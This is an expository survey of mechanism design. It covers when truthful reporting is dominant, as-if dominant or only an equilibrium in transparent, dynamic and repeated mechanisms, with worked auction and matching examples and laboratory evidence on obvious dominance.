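Even if reports are short, dominance may require the organiser to hide information useful to participants. Nagel and Saitto (2025), in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, call one mechanism more *transparent* than another if the moves and outcomes are the same but participants can tell more situations apart. In terms of illuminating steps, the organiser has divided some information sets.

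Transparency can make it easier to see that honesty is best. In a sealed second-price auction, Nora has to think through every bid Felix might have made. If she hears that he bid 8, she only needs to decide whether she would buy the painting for 8. Transparency also makes it easier to catch an organiser who breaks his own rules.

But Nagel and Saitto show that honesty stays dominant when the organiser reveals everything only if it is then obviously dominant. When everyone sees everything, the others can respond to the truth in the worst way for Felix and to a lie in the best way. Obvious dominance requires that Felix do at least as well with the truth even then. If honesty fails this test, it stops being dominant at some level of transparency, although it remains an ex post equilibrium.

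The vote between L, M and R has obviously dominant strategies. But no mechanism with obviously dominant strategies can reproduce the outcomes of deferred acceptance in general, or of the Vickrey auction with several identical units. In these cases, the organiser has to choose between dominance and full transparency.

Under deferred acceptance, honesty is dominant if students see only their own menus, but also telling them the result of each round is enough to change that. Suppose schools a, b and c have one place each. School a ranks Nora first, then Ines, then Felix, while b ranks Ines first, then Felix, then Nora. Felix prefers a, then b, then c. Ines applies to a and, if rejected, to b. Nora applies to b, then to c if she is rejected in the first round or to a if she is rejected in the second. If Felix honestly applies to a first, he is rejected and applies to b, which rejects Nora in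 the second round. She then takes a from Ines, who takes b from Felix, leaving him with c. If he instead applies to b first, Nora is rejected in the first round and goes to c, so he keeps his place at b.

If Felix honestly starts with a, he loses to Ines. In the second round, he takes Nora's place at b. Nora then takes Ines's place at a, Ines takes Felix's place at b, and he ends up at c. If he starts with b instead, Nora loses her place in the first round and goes to c, and Felix keeps b.

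### What an ex post equilibrium assumes

In the last example, honesty is still an ex post equilibrium, so Felix would have no reason to lie if the others were honest. But as Nagel and Saitto point out, he can rely on this only if he expects the others to follow particular strategies. He also has to expect them to make particular choices when they are indifferent, and the bidder who bids 0 once she can't win doesn't meet that expectation.

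In *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* (2004), Ausubel uses a stronger guarantee for mechanisms with stages, called *ex post perfect equilibrium*. It requires the strategies to be best replies to each other from every point onwards, whatever has happened before and whatever people's types are. So even after somebody makes a mistake, honesty is still best from then on, provided the others are also honest from then on.

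Ausubel applies this idea to an auction for several identical items. The price rises, and at each price the bidders say how many items they want. They may reduce this number but not increase it. If a bidder's rivals together want fewer items than are for sale, she is certain to get the difference. She has *clinched* those items, and she pays for each one the price at which she clinched it.

In his example, five licences are for sale and nobody may buy more than three. Prices are in millions of dollars.

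| Price | A wants | B wants | C wants | D wants | E wants | Newly clinched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | none |
| 65 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | one by A |
| 75 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | one each by A and C |
| 85 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | one each by A and C |

At a price of 65, the other bidders want only four of the five licences, so A is certain to get one and buys it for 65. She pays 65 + 75 + 85 = 225 for her three licences, and C pays 75 + 85 = 160 for two. A Vickrey auction for several items would give the same result.

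If everyone paid the final price instead, A would have a reason to understate her demand. The licences are worth 123, 113 and 103 to her, so she would gain 84 from buying all three at 85 each. By giving up the third licence when the price reached 75, she could end the auction and gain 86 from the other two. Under Ausubel's rule, giving up the third licence does not make the first two cheaper.

### Public and private dropouts

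The auctioneer can announce all bids, only the total demand, or only that the auction is still open. In Nagel and Saitto's comparison, honest bidding is dominant if bidders don't learn when others reduce their demand, but only an ex post equilibrium if the auctioneer announces the reductions after each price.

For example, suppose two identical prints are for sale. Nora values the first at 10 and the second at 4, so if she is honest, she reduces her demand from two to one when the price reaches 4. Felix plans to make the same reduction at 4 if Nora has already made hers at 3, and at 9 otherwise. If Nora is honest, she gets one print for 9 and gains 1. If she reduces her demand at 3, she gets one for 4 and gains 6. Felix can't follow this plan if the auctioneer keeps reductions private.

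Ausubel stated that honest bidding is an ex post perfect equilibrium of his auction. Okamoto (2018) found a counterexample to the general claim and modified the auction so that the claim holds. This guarantee is weaker than dominance, but it can still require careful rules because it has to cover situations that nobody reaches by bidding honestly.

### Picking objects

*Pick-an-object Mechanisms*, by Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov, studies another group of mechanisms with this guarantee. Each person picks an object from a menu, and if the organiser rejects her pick, he offers her a smaller menu without it. She gets the last object she picked. Since any pick may be her last, she has a simple reason to choose her favourite.

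Not every rule fits this format. Suppose a rule gives Nora painting a if she ranks the paintings a, b, c, painting c if she ranks them a, c, b, and nothing otherwise. If she picks a, the organiser still needs to know whether she prefers b or c. But he can ask only by permanently removing a from the menu, and she should get a if she prefers b to c.

The format works if, whenever the organiser needs more information, he can already rule out at least one person's latest pick. Bó and Hakimov call this property *monotonic discoverability*. They show that if a rule has this property and is strategy-proof, picking one's favourite from each menu is an ex post perfect equilibrium. Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles are examples.

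In some cases, truth-telling is even dominant. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) explains this for the serial dictatorship. Everyone first picks from all the objects. The organiser then goes through the people in order of priority and gives each person her current pick. Anyone with lower priority who picked the same object has to pick again. What remains when a person's turn comes depends only on the people ahead of her. They never see her picks, so their behaviour can't depend on hers, and she can't gain by picking anything but her favourite.

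### Dominance against people who do not react

Ex post perfection doesn't remove the problem of indifference. In the *ultimatum game*, Felix proposes how to split a dollar, and Nora accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. In one ex post perfect equilibrium, Felix demands the whole dollar and Nora accepts any offer. But Nora then gets nothing whether she accepts or refuses, so Felix has little reason to count on her consent.

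Nagel and Saitto propose a guarantee that excludes such cases but allows more transparency than dominance. Take a mechanism and withhold as much news as possible without changing the moves. (Some news is unavoidable, for example if people's options depend on what others have done.) Call a plan *non-reactive* if a person could still follow it after this change. A mechanism is *as-if dominant* if it meets two conditions:

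1. Everyone has at least one strategy that is a best reply to all non-reactive plans of the others.
2. Every combination of such strategies is an ex post equilibrium.

To write the first condition as a formula, let g be the outcome of the mechanism. Person i needs a strategy sᵢ such that

g(sᵢ(θᵢ), s₋ᵢ) is at least as good for type θᵢ as g(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ), for all θᵢ, all sᵢ′ and all non-reactive s₋ᵢ.

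Without the word "non-reactive", this would be the definition of dominance. A person who overlooks that others may react to her will therefore think the strategy is dominant. Nothing she observes will prove her wrong, because any single course of play could have come from others following non-reactive plans. Under the second condition, even a person who does consider reactions cannot gain by departing from her own strategy if everyone else uses strategies that meet the first condition.

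The open second-price auction meets the first condition but not the second. If Felix bids 5, 8 or 12 before Nora does, her non-reactive plans are to bid 7, 10 or 13 whatever he bids, and his honest bid is a best reply to each. But suppose the painting is worth 7 to Nora.

| Felix's bid | Nora's best replies |
|---|---|
| 5 | 7, 10 or 13 |
| 8 | 7 |
| 12 | 7 or 10 |

Felix's rival loses nothing by planning to bid 10 if he bids 12 and 7 otherwise. If the painting is worth 12 to Felix, he then gains 2 by bidding honestly and 5 by bidding 8. Her plan and his honest bidding are therefore not an ex post equilibrium, although each is a best reply to every non-reactive plan of the other bidder.

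Every mechanism in which everyone has a dominant strategy is as-if dominant. Nagel and Saitto show that this wider class also includes Ausubel's auction with public dropouts and versions of deferred acceptance and top trading cycles in which people learn the result of each round. In the example with two prints, no type of Felix would choose his plan as a best reply to Nora's non-reactive plans. If the second print is worth more than 4 to him, he has no reason to give it up at 4, and if it is worth less than 9, he has no reason to wait until 9.

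### Hiding only the leading bid

Nagel and Saitto use as-if dominance to explain the design of auctions on eBay. A rising-price auction would require all bidders to be present at the same time. On eBay, they can bid at any time before a deadline and raise their bids later. The second-price rule applies, except that the winner pays the seller's minimum price if that is higher.

The website could keep honesty dominant in such an auction by revealing nothing about earlier bids. As-if dominance allows the website to reveal much more, requiring only that, for every amount b, nobody learns whether someone else has already bid at least b until the final price is certain to be at least b.

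The *online English auction* reveals as much as this condition permits. A new bidder sees the minimum price, who has bid and when, and the amount of every bid except the leading one.

Suppose Felix has bid 20 and Ines has bid 12 for a painting that is worth 15 to Nora. Nora sees that Felix is leading and that the price is at least 12. For all she knows, Felix bid 13, so she has a reason to bid 15. If the website showed her his bid of 20, she would know she could not win at a profit, and any bid below 20 would be equally good for her. Felix might then pay 12, 15 or 19, depending on her bid, and she could base that bid on his.

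Honesty is still not dominant in the online English auction. Nora might plan to bid 19 if Felix has bid only once and to stay out if he has bid twice. If the painting is worth 20 to Felix, he gains 1 by bidding 20 straight away but 8 by bidding 13 first and then raising to 20. But bidding 19 is risky for Nora, because she would pay more than 15 if Felix had bid 17. Her plan therefore fails the first condition of as-if dominance.

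The hidden bid also protects buyers from sellers who bid on their own items. A seller who knew that Felix had bid 20 could enter a fake bid of 19. Nagel and Saitto show that a seller can't expect to gain from fake bids if the leading bid is hidden. Their result assumes that he sets the best minimum price, that the bidders' values are independent draws from a suitable distribution, and that each bidder comes once and bids honestly. If the website reveals more, he can sometimes expect to gain.

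### Deleting bad strategies in rounds

Some as-if dominant mechanisms also lead to honesty if people reason about each other's rationality. A strategy is *dominated* if another one is never worse and sometimes better. If we assume nobody uses dominated strategies, we can delete them. Others may then become dominated, and we can delete those too. A mechanism is *weak dominance solvable* if this process leaves everyone with a single strategy, apart from differences that never affect the outcome.

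In a mechanism with separate rounds, we can rule out dishonest choices one round at a time, starting with the last. Nobody can react to a choice in the last round, so we can rule out dishonest choices there first. After that, a choice in the second-last round can no longer provoke a harmful reaction, so we can rule out dishonest choices there too, and so on back to the first round.

Nagel and Saitto give conditions under which this works in an as-if dominant mechanism. Honesty must remain the only best way to continue against non-reactive plans, even after a mistake, and every non-reactive plan must match the honest behavior of some type. Ausubel's auction with public dropouts meets these conditions, as do the versions of deferred acceptance and top trading cycles with public rounds. Ausubel had already proved the result for his auction, assuming that bidders assign positive probability to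 every possible type of their rivals.

The online English auction fails because bidders who can't win may have several equally good losing bids. But as-if dominance doesn't depend on this reasoning, which can take many steps. It is enough that people either ignore others' reactions or expect others to use strategies that meet the first condition of as-if dominance.

### Rationality or openness

A dominant strategy requires only that a participant act in her own interest, and it protects her even from people willing to lose money to hurt her. As-if dominance lacks this protection, which matters most when the same people meet repeatedly. A supplier who regularly competes for government contracts may accept a loss today to punish a rival for bidding honestly. Nagel and Saitto also warn that transparency can help such bidders collude, and they recommend as-if dominance mainly for people who rarely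 deal with each other.

The argument for transparency is that people can't benefit from a dominant strategy they don't recognise. In several of the experiments Nagel and Saitto cite, people told the truth more often in the more transparent mechanism, even though truth-telling was no longer dominant.

Dominance also depends on the organiser following the rules. Ausubel imagines a sealed second-price auction in which the winner bids $1 billion for a licence and the next bidder bids $100 million. After opening the envelopes, the auctioneer could, with a friend's agreement, add a bid of $997 million in the friend's name. Because she bid honestly, the winner would then pay almost $900 million more, and she would have no way to tell. In an online English auction, she can check that another bidder submitted the bid that sets her price.

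## What happens when private information arrives over time?

An organiser rents out a studio by the day and holds a sealed second-price auction for each day. Felix values each day at 5. Nora bids 3 on day one. On day two, she bids 0 if she won the first auction and 10 if she lost it.

| Felix's first bid | Day one | Day two | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (honest) | wins at a price of 3 | bids 5 and loses to Nora's bid of 10 | 2 |
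| 0 | loses | bids 5 and wins at a price of 0 | 5 |

Truthful bidding is not a dominant strategy for Felix, even though Nora never sees his bids, because her day-two bid can depend on whether she got the studio on day one. The organiser can't hide that result from her. The organiser could make truthful bidding dominant by collecting the bids for both days in advance, but then nobody could use what they learned on day one when bidding for day two.

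Nora may have good reasons for her plan. Suppose she needs the studio for only one day, which is worth 10 to her, and she expects to be able to rent it for 3 on day two. If she loses the day-one auction, she still expects to gain 7, so she wants to win it only if the price is below 3. If she wins, a second day is worth nothing to her, so her type on day two depends on what happened on day one.

### Honesty one period at a time

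The usual response is to require a weaker condition than dominance. In *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, Bergemann and Välimäki (2010) study mechanisms in which everyone reports their current type each period. They call such a mechanism *periodic ex post incentive compatible* if, in every period, honesty is a best reply to honesty from the others, whatever has happened so far and whatever the others' current types are.

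Felix's honest bids meet this condition if Nora bids what each day is worth to her and day one doesn't affect her value for day two. The condition resembles Ausubel's ex post perfect equilibrium, but it can't cover information that nobody has yet, because a person who learns something tomorrow may regret today's honest report.

### The dynamic pivot mechanism

Bergemann and Välimäki's mechanism charges each person for the harm her presence does to the others, as a second-price auction does. Here, the harm also includes the effect of today's decision on the others in the future.

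In each period, the organiser collects the reports and takes the decision a that maximises everyone's expected total value from now on. He also works out the decision a₋ᵢ that he would take if person i were absent. Let vⱼ(a) be the value of decision a to person j today. Let W₋ᵢ(a) be the highest total that the people other than i can expect from tomorrow on, without i, if today's decision is a. A benefit tomorrow counts δ times as much as the same benefit today, where δ is less than 1. Person i then pays

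pᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ [vⱼ(a₋ᵢ) − vⱼ(a)] + δ[W₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) − W₋ᵢ(a)].

The first part is what the others lose today, and the second is what they lose later.

For example, suppose Nora, Felix and Ines each need the studio for one day, which is worth 10, 8 and 4 to them, and δ is 1/2. The best order is Nora, Felix, Ines. Without Nora, Felix would use the studio today, so the others lose 8 today. But if Nora uses it today, Felix and Ines can both use it later, which is worth 8 + 4/2 = 10 as of tomorrow. Without Nora, only Ines would be left by then, with a value of 4. So Nora pays 8 + (4 − 10)/2 = 5. If there were only one day to sell, she would pay 8. The next day, Felix pays 2 for delaying Ines, and Ines pays nothing the day after.

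To see why honesty is best, suppose the others are honest and Nora will be honest from tomorrow on. (It is enough to rule out lies in a single period.) From tomorrow on, she will gain the difference that she makes to the total, which is everyone's expected total with her minus the others' total without her. If we add her value today and subtract her payment, most of the terms cancel. What remains is

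- everyone's expected total from today on, given today's decision,
- minus the total that the others could expect from today on if she were absent.

Her report doesn't affect the second amount. If she is honest, the organiser chooses the decision that makes the first as large as possible.

### Learning by using the studio

In the example with three users, everyone knows their value at the start, so a static mechanism would work as well. That changes if users learn what the studio is worth to them by using it.

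Suppose Nora knows that a day in the studio is always worth 5 to her. For Felix, every day is worth 8 or every day is worth 0, with equal probability, and he will find out which after one day. If δ is 0.9, all future days together count nine times as much as today. Letting Nora have the studio forever is worth 5 + 9 × 5 = 50. Letting Felix try it first is worth 4 today, plus 9 × 8 if he likes it or 9 × 5 if he doesn't and Nora takes over, which makes 62.5 on average. So Felix should go first, even though his expected value today is lower than Nora's.

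Felix pays 5 for each day he uses the studio. He expects to lose 1 on the first day, but he gains 3 on every later day if he likes the studio. His total expected gain is −1 + (1/2) × 9 × 3 = 12.5, which equals the difference he makes to the total. If the studio turns out to be worth nothing to him, he will wish he had reported a lower value on the first day, which is why the guarantee holds only period by period.

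With only two bidders, the winner always pays the loser's current expected value. Bergemann and Välimäki show that with more bidders, the price is higher than the highest expected value among the losers. This is because, without the winner, the organiser could give the studio to one loser and switch to another if the first was disappointed with it, and the price includes the value of this option.

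The mechanism never has to pay anyone, and nobody ever does better by leaving it. Bergemann and Välimäki also prove that, if the set of possible preferences is rich enough, it is the only efficient mechanism that has these guarantees and stops charging or paying people as soon as they can no longer affect any decision.

But truth-telling is still not a dominant strategy. If today's decision doesn't affect anyone's later values, the second part of the payment formula is zero, and the studio's mechanism is a second-price auction every day. Nora's plan from the two-day auction therefore works here too. The organiser predicts her future from her current report, and his prediction is wrong if her later reports depend on whether she won today.

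The mechanism also assumes private values. Nath, Zoeter and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, consider hospitals that send scans to outside experts, where each participant's value depends on the others' skills. They cite an impossibility result that applies even when there is only one period. In typical settings of this kind, if a person's information has several dimensions, honesty can be an ex post equilibrium under a deterministic rule only if the rule always chooses the same outcome. Their mechanism avoids this by having people report their types before the decision and the value they experienced after it. The organiser sets the payments after the second report. They prove that honesty is an ex post equilibrium within each period if the decision is which group of people to select and each member's value depends only on the types of those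 selected.

### Balancing the budget

The dynamic pivot mechanism usually leaves the organiser with a surplus, which is awkward for partners who want to keep their money among themselves. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) constructs an efficient mechanism in which the payments always add up to zero, but honesty is only *Bayesian incentive compatible*, meaning it is best on average for people who have the right beliefs about each other and expect the others to be honest.

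Their *balanced team mechanism* pays each person the change that her new report makes to the others' expected total value. The organiser calculates this change using everyone else's reports from the previous round, and the others share the cost equally. If Nora is honest, her new reports match on average the forecast based on her old ones, so the payments to her average zero. Felix's share of them therefore also averages zero whatever he reports, so it doesn't distort his incentives.

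Csóka (2021), in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, shows how easily this can fail when there are at least three people. In a version of his example, Nora and Felix may hold an exhibition at Ines's house, which would cost Ines 6. Nora and Felix would each gain 4 if their own new work turns out well and 1 if it doesn't. Each work has an even chance of turning out well, independently of the other. The exhibition is worth holding only if both do, because 4 + 4 is more than the cost of 6 and 4 + 1 is less.

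On Monday, each reports the chance that their work will turn out well, which is still 1/2. On Friday, they know how it turned out and report again. If Felix does well and the exhibition goes ahead, Nora gains 4 and Ines loses 6, a combined loss of 2. Felix therefore pays 2 × (Nora's previous report) × (the increase in his own reported chance). If he lowers his reported chance, he receives money by the same formula.

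If both are honest, each gains 1 on average. But suppose both report 0 on Monday and 1 on Friday, regardless of the truth. On Monday, each receives 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. On Friday, each pays nothing, because the other's previous report was 0. The exhibition always goes ahead and is worth 2.5 on average to each of them. Each also pays half of the other's 1/2, so each gains 2.5 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 2.75, while Ines loses 6.5.

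Nora and Felix don't need to arrange this in advance. If Nora reports 0 on Monday, Felix can report 1 on Friday for free. This never leaves him worse off than honesty would, and it leaves him better off if his work turned out badly but Nora then reports that hers turned out well. If Nora expects him to do this, she can raise her average gain from 1 to 2 by reporting 0 on Monday and the truth on Friday.

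Honesty is an equilibrium only because everyone believes that the others' latest reports are the best available forecast. Csóka argues that if Nora's forecast of Felix's type has even a tiny chance of differing slightly from his latest report, no equilibrium close to honesty exists. He also objects that Athey and Segal's mechanism has to assume both that people know nothing about each other beyond the public record and that everyone's initial type is public.

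### Csóka's remedy

Csóka changes two things. First, the organiser processes new reports one at a time, so that he judges each against the other participants' latest reports. Second, the other participants no longer share each payment equally. Those whose prospects improve because of a report pay for the improvement, and those whose prospects worsen receive compensation.

The table shows what happens if Nora and Felix try the same trick and the organiser processes Nora's report first each day.

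| | Nora | Felix | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora reports 0 on Monday | +0.5 | +1 | −1.5 |
| Felix reports 0 on Monday, then Nora reports 1 on Friday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Felix reports 1 on Friday | −4 | −2 | +6 |
| Average value of the exhibition | +2.5 | +2.5 | −6 |
| Total | −1 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

Nora and Felix now gain 0.5 between them instead of the 2 they would have gained by being honest. Ines loses 1.5 on average, the same as if everyone had been honest, because the payments offset every change in her prospects.

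Csóka calls the result an *efficient Nash equilibrium with guaranteed expected payoffs*. Each honest person can expect at least a certain amount whatever the others do, and these amounts add up to the highest total the group can achieve. In the example, the amounts are 1 for Nora, 1 for Felix and −1.5 for Ines. The guarantee also protects against collusion. If some people lie together, the honest ones can still expect at least their guaranteed amounts, so the liars can expect at most the rest of the maximum total, which they could have had by being honest.

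This is weaker than dominance, since a person may still do better by lying against some plans. But unlike an ex post equilibrium, it limits how much the others' reactions can hurt an honest person. The mechanism still requires initial types to be public, which Csóka regards as its one unresolved weakness. People must also be able to keep a new type secret until they report it.

### The revelation principle with several stages

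All these mechanisms ask people to report new information directly as it arrives. A version of the revelation principle shows that an organiser who is content with an equilibrium need not consider mechanisms of any other kind.

In a multistage game, people may both learn things and take actions along the way. In the direct procedure, everyone confidentially tells a mediator at each stage what they have just learned and done, and he confidentially recommends an action to each of them. By the revelation principle, if people can reach an outcome in equilibrium with some system of communication, they can also reach it in an equilibrium of this procedure in which everyone is honest and follows the recommendations.

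Françoise Forges proved this for Nash equilibrium in 1986. The argument extends the one with the clerk who bids for Nora. Each person's clerk now also tells her what to do, and the mediator does the work of all the clerks, so people have fewer ways to deviate.

Nash equilibrium allows people to plan absurd reactions to events that never happen. *Sequential equilibrium* rules this out by requiring every reaction to be sensible, given beliefs that could have arisen from small mistakes. In *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) prove that the revelation principle does not always hold for sequential equilibrium.

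In one example, a player will punish another only if he is certain that she made a particular mistake under particular circumstances. After making the mistake, she would lie to the mediator to avoid the punishment, so a recommendation to punish can't make the first player certain. The mediator can solve this by adding a message, a "free pass", in which he promises to ignore her report, so she has no reason to lie. The mediator never sends this message in equilibrium, but the possibility that he sent it by mistake is enough to support the belief that justifies the punishment.

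Roger Myerson showed in 1986 how to calculate what is achievable under a related concept, by taking the Nash equilibria of the direct procedure and excluding those with *codominated* actions. An action is codominated if no belief could justify it when people expect the others to avoid such actions later. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that exactly the same outcomes are possible in sequential equilibrium, provided the mediator may use one additional message.

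The complication disappears if people only report and the organiser takes all the decisions, as in the studio auctions. In finite games of this kind, every Nash equilibrium outcome is also an outcome of an honest sequential equilibrium of the direct procedure. But the principle concerns equilibria, so it doesn't make honesty dominant, even in a direct and confidential procedure like the two-day auction.

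### Repeating the same decision

When a group makes a decision only once, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem often implies that only dictatorial rules can be implemented in dominant strategies. Kalai and Ledyard (1998) prove in *Repeated Implementation* that if the group makes the same kind of decision repeatedly and the organiser is patient, he can implement any rule he cares about in dominant strategies.

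Two conditions make this possible. Mezzetti and Renou (2015) point out in *Repeated Nash Implementation* that people's preferences stay the same in every period, and that the organiser achieves the right outcome only from some point on, possibly in the distant future, so he has to be patient enough not to mind the early decisions. This doesn't conflict with Gibbard's theorem, because an outcome is now a whole sequence of decisions, and people with fixed preferences can't rank those sequences in every possible way.

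If preferences change from period to period, the known results rely on weaker concepts than dominant strategies. Lee and Sabourian (2011), in *Efficient Repeated Implementation*, assume that the participants know each other's current preferences but the organiser doesn't. Their goal is for every Nash equilibrium to give the outcome that a rule prescribes in every period. With some minor qualifications, this is possible in an infinitely repeated problem if and only if the rule is efficient for the participants. Mezzetti and Renou explain that the result applies to patient participants, who would agree among themselves to replace an inefficient rule with something they all prefer.

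Mezzetti and Renou show that two periods can achieve something impossible in one. A seller offers an item that is equally likely to be worth 10 or 14 to the buyer, and the organiser wants the buyer to pay exactly what it is worth. The buyer and seller know the quality, but the organiser doesn't. In a single period, he can't rule out an equilibrium in which they treat an item worth 14 as if it were worth 10. With two periods, he can let the seller object in the first and receive a fixed price of 11 in the second. She objects if she expects to get only 10 whatever the quality, but not if she expects honest dealing in the second period, which would give her 12 on average.

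People's preferences may also be private. In *From Equals to Despots*, Carrasco and Fuchs study a group that repeatedly chooses a joint action, such as a monetary policy, without using payments. Each person has a new private ideal each time, and the best choice would be an average of these ideals. But if the group simply averaged the reports, anyone with an extreme ideal would exaggerate it. The group can discourage this by giving extreme reports more weight today in return for less influence later. Carrasco and Fuchs prove that this scheme can get as close as desired to full efficiency if people are patient enough, although honesty is best only on average.

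Influence shifts a little with every decision, and these shifts don't cancel out in the long run. Carrasco and Fuchs show that, for any given degree of patience, the best scheme eventually gives all the influence to one person, even though the group begins as equals.

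## Do people find the dominant strategy more easily in a dynamic mechanism?

People often miss a dominant strategy, even when nobody can react to them. In an experiment by Cason and Plott (2014), each subject had a card worth $2 and named the lowest price they would accept. If a randomly drawn price was at least that high, they sold the card at the drawn price. Naming $2 is dominant for the same reason that bidding honestly is dominant in a second-price auction. But Linchen Zhang notes in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* that five out of six subjects named a different price on their first decision.

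Kagel, Harstad and Levin found in 1987 that people tend to bid too much in sealed second-price auctions. High stakes don't seem to prevent such mistakes. Several studies have found applicants misreporting their preferences in real deferred acceptance procedures, including one that assigns new doctors to hospitals.

Li suggests that people make these mistakes because they misunderstand the mechanism. Wrong beliefs about other people can't explain the mistakes, because a dominant strategy is a best reply whatever a person believes about the others.

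### When is a dominant strategy obvious?

Kagel and his colleagues found that people are more likely to bid honestly in a rising-price clock auction than in a sealed second-price auction, although the two are strategically equivalent. Li argues that this is because honest bidding is *obviously dominant* in the clock auction, meaning that at any point where a bidder might first deviate, the worst outcome from staying honest is at least as good as the best outcome from deviating.

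Suppose the painting is worth 10 to Nora, and nobody wins if there is a tie.

| Nora's decision | Worst gain from honesty | Best gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed auction: bid 10 or 13 | 0 | 10 |
| Clock at 7: stay until 10 or leave now | 0 | 0 |
| Clock at 10: leave or stay | 0 | 0 |

In the sealed auction, a bid of 13 might win the painting for nothing, and a bid of 10 might lose. To see that 10 is the better bid, Nora has to compare the two against each possible rival bid in turn, which economists call *contingent reasoning*. In the clock auction, she only has to compare the range of possible results from each choice.

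Li proves that obviously dominant strategies are exactly those that people can recognise without contingent reasoning. Li considers someone who knows which results each plan can have, but not which behaviour by the others leads to which result. A strategy is obviously dominant if and only if it is dominant in every mechanism that looks the same to this person. Honest bidding in a second-price auction is dominant but not obviously dominant, because this person can't tell that auction from a third-price auction, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid. In both, a bidder either wins and pays no more than her bid, or loses and pays nothing. But honesty isn't dominant in the third-price auction. If Nora values the item at 10 and the others bid 12 and 4, she gains 6 by bidding 13 and nothing by bidding 10.

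Li also proves a theorem about trust. Suppose the organiser talks to people one at a time and can make each person only promises that the person could catch him breaking. He can then carry out a rule in dominant strategies exactly when some mechanism carries it out in obviously dominant strategies.

### Which rules allow obviously dominant strategies?

The usual revelation principle doesn't work for obvious dominance, because collecting all the reports at once turns a clock auction into a sealed-bid one. Bade and Gonczarowski's gradual revelation principle replaces it, so the organiser need only consider mechanisms in which people take turns publicly narrowing down their types.

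Bade and Gonczarowski use this principle to find which efficient rules qualify, and few familiar ones do. For example, honesty is not obviously dominant when three people take turns reporting their ideal room temperature and the median is chosen. Suppose the first to speak has an ideal of 20 degrees. If she says 20, the other two might both say 25, and she gets 25. If she says 18, the others might both say 20, and she gets her ideal.

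Choosing the lowest ideal does work. The organiser can start at the lowest temperature and raise it one degree at a time until someone says stop. If the current temperature is below a person's ideal, waiting can't leave her with a temperature she likes less.

Selling several items is also a problem. In one of Bade and Gonczarowski's examples, a bidder values a bottle of wine at 4, and the price has reached 3. A violin auction will follow. If she leaves now, she might get the violin for free, but if she stays, she might lose both auctions. Staying is therefore not obviously dominant, although it would be if the wine were the only item. They prove that with more than one item, no auction has obviously dominant strategies if it always gives the items to the bidders who value them most and charges losers nothing.

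In matching, Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018) show that if schools may have any priorities, no mechanism with obviously dominant strategies always produces a *stable* assignment. (An assignment is stable if no student and school would both prefer each other to what they have.)

An organiser who insists on a mechanism with obviously dominant strategies may therefore have to accept a worse outcome, though the loss is sometimes limited. Li cites work showing that if items are substitutes and the bidders' types are independent, some such mechanism achieves at least half of the highest possible expected value.

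He could also settle for a requirement between ordinary and obvious dominance. Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2024), in *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition*, divide the participants into groups. Each person takes the plans of her own group as given and compares the worst outcome of honesty with the best outcome of a lie, over everything that people outside her group might do. This is ordinary dominance if there is only one group, and obvious dominance if each person is a group of her own.

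### Clocks in the laboratory

Li tested obvious dominance at Ohio State University with 144 students in groups of four. Each group played ten rounds of either a sealed second-price auction or a clock auction for a cash prize. The table shows the average distance between the second-highest bid, which sets the price, and the second-highest value.

| | Sealed bids | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
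| Rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |

These errors are large, since the winner could expect to earn only about $4 if everyone bid honestly. People might have been more familiar with clock auctions, so Li also ran ten rounds with an unusual extra rule that the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount. The errors were again more than twice as large with sealed bids as with a clock.

The pattern was similar when the groups divided four cash prizes by serial dictatorship. When people submitted rankings, 36% of games ended differently than they would have with honest rankings, compared with 7% when people took turns picking a prize. The most common mistake in the rankings was to swap the top two prizes.

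The groups stayed together and saw results after each round, so they could react to each other. Honesty was dominant in each round by itself, but not in the series as a whole. Li later ran the serial dictatorship with 404 new subjects, who played only once and for stakes twelve times as high. The error rates were almost the same as before, at 40% and 8%.

But Li's two auctions differ in more than obviousness. In the clock auction, bidders also watched the price rise and could see how many rivals remained. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) introduced these features separately. In their *passive clock* auction, people submit sealed bids and then watch a clock determine the outcome. Nobody can act once the clock starts, so this is strategically still a sealed-bid auction.

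Zhang summarises how much each change contributed to closing the gap in honest bidding between the sealed auction and the full clock auction.

| Change | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Bidders watch a clock after bidding | about half |
| Bidders decide while the clock is running | 12% (not significant) |
| Bidders also see their rivals leave | almost 40% |

Only the second change makes honesty obviously dominant. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that the difference between the two auctions offers "rather limited support" for the theory of obviousness. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, a summary of the study, they argue that people don't look for dominant strategies and so miss even the obvious ones. They argue that people instead discover these strategies through feedback, and that how a mechanism presents the feedback matters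 a great deal. The timing fits this account. The passive clock's benefit arrived about one round later than the ordinary clock's, because bidders had to watch the passive clock once before it could help them.

### Stop or continue

Asking people to decide in stages doesn't always help them find the dominant strategy. *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler* (Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura, 2026) compares two rules for exchanging objects that lie on a line, such as offices ordered by size. Preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has a favorite size and likes an office less the further it is from that size in either direction.

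The two rules were top trading cycles and Sophie Bade's *Crawler*. Under the Crawler, people leave with the office they hold if it is their favourite among those left, and two neighbours swap if each prefers the other's office. In the gradual version, a person first chooses to stay put or picks a direction, then decides at each stage whether to stop or continue.

Honesty is obviously dominant in this version. Suppose Nora holds office 2 and most wants office 4. If she stops, she gets office 2. If she continues and is honest from then on, she gets office 2 or one she likes better.

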